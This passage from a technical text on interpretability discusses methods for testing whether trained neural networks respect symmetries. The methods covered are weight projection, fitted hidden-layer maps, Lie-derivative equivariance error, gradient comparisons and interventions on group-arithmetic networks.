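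Projection also shrinks the weights, because it removes the share $r(W)$ of their squared norm. Some of the damage can therefore come from weaker activations instead of lost information. Bökman and Kahl's merging experiment, which is almost a projection, includes a rescaling step that corrects for this. The accuracy of one ResNet50 trained without labels fell from 68% to 51% after merging without the correction, and to 59% with it. For a network trained with an invariance loss, the merged accuracy was 74.5% with or without the correction.

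Projection can also help detect compensation. If we project only $W_1$ in the example above, the sum becomes a diagonal matrix with entries $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$, which has a residual of 20%. Projecting $W_1$ thus makes a symmetric network asymmetric. If we project both $W_1$ and $W_2$, each becomes half the identity and the sum doesn't change. An analyst who finds that projecting a circuit does damage, but projecting the whole layer doesn't, should look for a compensating component in the rest of the layer.

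### Why passing is not proof

A circuit can pass every symmetry check and still compute the wrong thing. Suppose a network should add two hours on a 12-hour clock but always answers $x + y + 1$. Shifting the inputs by $j$ and $k$ shifts its answer by $j + k$, as the task requires, so the network has the full symmetry of addition but is wrong on every input. This is an example of the all-or-nothing accuracy described earlier. An incomplete algorithm can also be symmetric. The sign circuit has exactly bi-equivariant scores, but it only narrows the answer to half the group.

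Even a correct network can pass without using the algorithm the analyst has in mind. A lookup table for the 12-hour clock needs 144 hidden neurons, one for each pair of inputs. The neuron for the pair $(a, b)$ computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big([x = a] + [y = b] - 1\big),$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. It is active only for its own pair, and it raises the score of $a + b$. Shifting the inputs by $j$ and $k$ turns the neuron for $(a, b)$ into the neuron for $(a+j, b+k)$, so the hidden action is a permutation and every layer has a residual of zero. The network has memorised the whole table, yet the check gives the same result as for a network that rotates a dial. Had it memorised only part of the table, some neurons would have no partner and it would fail.

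Telling these two networks apart requires looking at features that the symmetry does not constrain, such as which irreps the neurons use. The dial uses only a few frequencies, while each neuron in the lookup table weights all frequencies equally.

### Fitting a hidden action to activations

Unlike a weight check, tests that run the network don't cover every possible input, but each can reveal something the weights alone don't.

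One such test is to fit a matrix $M$ that predicts how a transformation changes a hidden layer, as Shahverdi and colleagues did for mirroring. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this approach in 2015, and Bökman and Kahl describe it as fitting linear group representations to a network's hidden layers. The analyst has to measure the error on new inputs, so Shahverdi and colleagues fitted $M$ on 100,000 noise images and measured its error on another 100,000.

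A fitted map $M$ can reveal a symmetry in a deep hidden layer even if the analyst doesn't know how the symmetry acts there. $M$ can mix the layer's neurons in any linear way, not just reorder them. The fitted matrices must also compose correctly to count as a group action. For mirroring, applying $M$ twice should restore the original hidden state.

However, a symmetric network can have a hidden layer for which no such map exists. In the three-neuron network for the maximum, the inputs $(1,2)$ and $(0,2)$ both give the hidden state $(0,2,0)$. Swapping the entries gives the inputs $(2,1)$ and $(2,0)$, whose hidden states are $(1,1,0)$ and $(2,0,0)$. Since the same hidden state would have to map to two different ones, no function, and so no matrix, can map the hidden state before the swap to the one after it. Yet the output is 2 in all four cases. Like a failed weight check, a failed fit therefore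 doesn't prove that the network lacks the symmetry.

### Errors from small transformations

For continuous symmetries, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how quickly a network begins to break the symmetry as the transformation moves away from doing nothing. If $g_t$ is a rotation by a small angle $t$, the Lie derivative of $f$ at $x$ is

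$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} \rho_{\text{out}}(g_t)^{-1} f\big(\rho_{\text{in}}(g_t)\,x\big).$$

The local equivariance error is the average of $\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\|^2$ over the data, divided by the number of outputs. For a single matrix $W$, the Lie derivative is $(WA_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}}W)\,x$, where $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ are the infinitesimal generators. This is the commutation error from the weight check, applied to an input.

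The advantage of the Lie derivative is that it also covers nonlinear layers. If a network applies $h$ and then $f$, the chain rule gives

$$\mathcal{L}(f \circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where $df$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h(x)$. The total error is thus exactly the sum of the layers' errors, each carried forward through the later layers. The bound computed from weights has to assume the worst case at every layer, which is why it becomes so loose in deep networks.

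The total of the layers' contributions to the broken symmetry doesn't depend on how the symmetry is assumed to act on the hidden layer, but its division between layers does. Assuming a different generator for the hidden layer adds a term to one layer's contribution and subtracts the same term from the other's. A large contribution from one layer can therefore result from a wrong assumption about the generator.

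Gruver and colleagues applied the method to hundreds of pretrained image classifiers. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from the nonlinearities and from downsampling, which reduces the resolution of the maps. In vision transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most error.

They trace these errors to aliasing. A grid of pixels can represent only waves up to a certain frequency, and faster waves appear as slower ones. Applying ReLU to a smooth map creates sharp corners, which contain these faster waves. For example, on a row of 10 pixels, a wave with 7 cycles has the same values as one with 3 cycles that moves in the opposite direction. If the image moves by half a pixel, the 7-cycle wave and its 3-cycle substitute end up with opposite signs. They still agree after a whole-pixel shift, so a test that used only whole-pixel shifts would miss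 the error.

A weight check would also miss aliasing, because it assumes that the nonlinearity commutes with the group. Every weight matrix in a network could pass the check for small rotations, and the output could still break the symmetry. In one ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which suggests that aliasing was the main cause in all three cases.

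Gruver and colleagues found that the trained vision transformers were often more equivariant to small shifts than the convolutional networks, and that larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Bruintjes and colleagues later found lower scores for a vision transformer in its early and middle layers, but they looked for matching channels, while the Lie derivative measures the output. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) builds on the same measure to test whether a network works independently of its input's sampling frequency.

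The method doesn't apply to mirroring, calendar shifts or $S_5$, because those groups have no infinitesimal transformations. It also covers only small transformations of the chosen data, so a network could have a low error on upright photographs and still fail when they are turned upside down.

### Comparing gradients

Zhong and co-authors used gradients to study how networks trained on modular addition combine their two inputs. The gradient of a score with respect to an embedding shows how the score responds to small changes in that embedding. They measured gradient symmetry as the average cosine similarity between the gradients for the two inputs.

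Suppose the embeddings are points on a circle, $(\cos\omega x, \sin\omega x)$ and $(\cos\omega y, \sin\omega y)$, and the network multiplies their coordinates to compute the score $\cos(\omega(x+y-z))$. The two gradients are

$$\big(\cos\omega(z-y),\ \sin\omega(z-y)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\cos\omega(z-x),\ \sin\omega(z-x)\big).$$

The cosine similarity between the two gradients is $\cos(\omega(x-y))$, which averages to zero over all pairs of inputs. If the network instead adds the two embeddings first, the gradients are identical and their similarity is always 1.

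Swapping the two inputs doesn't change either network's scores, so a test for that symmetry wouldn't distinguish the networks. The gradient measure does distinguish them, because it depends on how a network combines its inputs. A low value therefore isn't evidence that a network breaks the symmetry of addition.

### Interventions that two algorithms pass

Researchers can also alter a network deliberately and see whether its performance changes as their explanation predicts. Stander and colleagues did this to test their coset account of networks trained on $S_5$. They made several predictions:

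- Exchanging the embeddings of the two inputs should destroy the network's accuracy, because one stores left cosets and the other right cosets.
- Flipping the sign of one input's weights should also destroy it, because the weights for matching cosets would no longer cancel. Flipping both signs should do no harm.
- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then respond whenever its two weights fail to cancel.
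- Adding noise with a mean of 1 before the ReLU should do more damage than adding noise with a mean of $-1$, because many neurons rely on sums close to zero.

All these predictions were correct. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so those networks can't be using cosets in the way the account describes. The table shows the mean accuracy and loss over 128 runs for each group.

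| Intervention | $S_5$, accuracy | $S_5$, loss | Modulo 53, accuracy | Modulo 53, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Flip the first input's sign | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value | 100% | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
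| Noise with mean $-1$ | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The addition networks had a higher loss before the interventions because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps. The interventions had effects in the same direction for both groups.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. In $S_5$, the order of multiplication matters, so exchanging the embeddings should harm any network that has learned the task. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value helps because $\text{ReLU}(t) = \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12|t|$. When the contributions from $\tfrac12 t$ cancel across neurons, as they do in the ρ-set circuit, using $|t|$ doubles the scores. If the correct answer already has the highest score, this raises its probability and lowers the loss. Stander and colleagues counted the improvement as evidence against the matrix-multiplication account, but it also occurs in networks that can't use cosets.

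Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. For instance, if flipping both signs had ruined the $S_5$ networks' performance, that would have been strong evidence against the coset account. Unlike a residual, an intervention can show that the network's performance depends on a particular feature of its weights.

An intervention can support one explanation over another only if the two predict different outcomes. To test the coset account, one could replace each neuron's weights with their averages over the cosets of its subgroup, then repeat this with random sets of the same size and compare the damage. If the account is right, only averaging over the random sets should do much damage. Both kinds of averaging would damage a network that solved the task with weights that varied within every coset.
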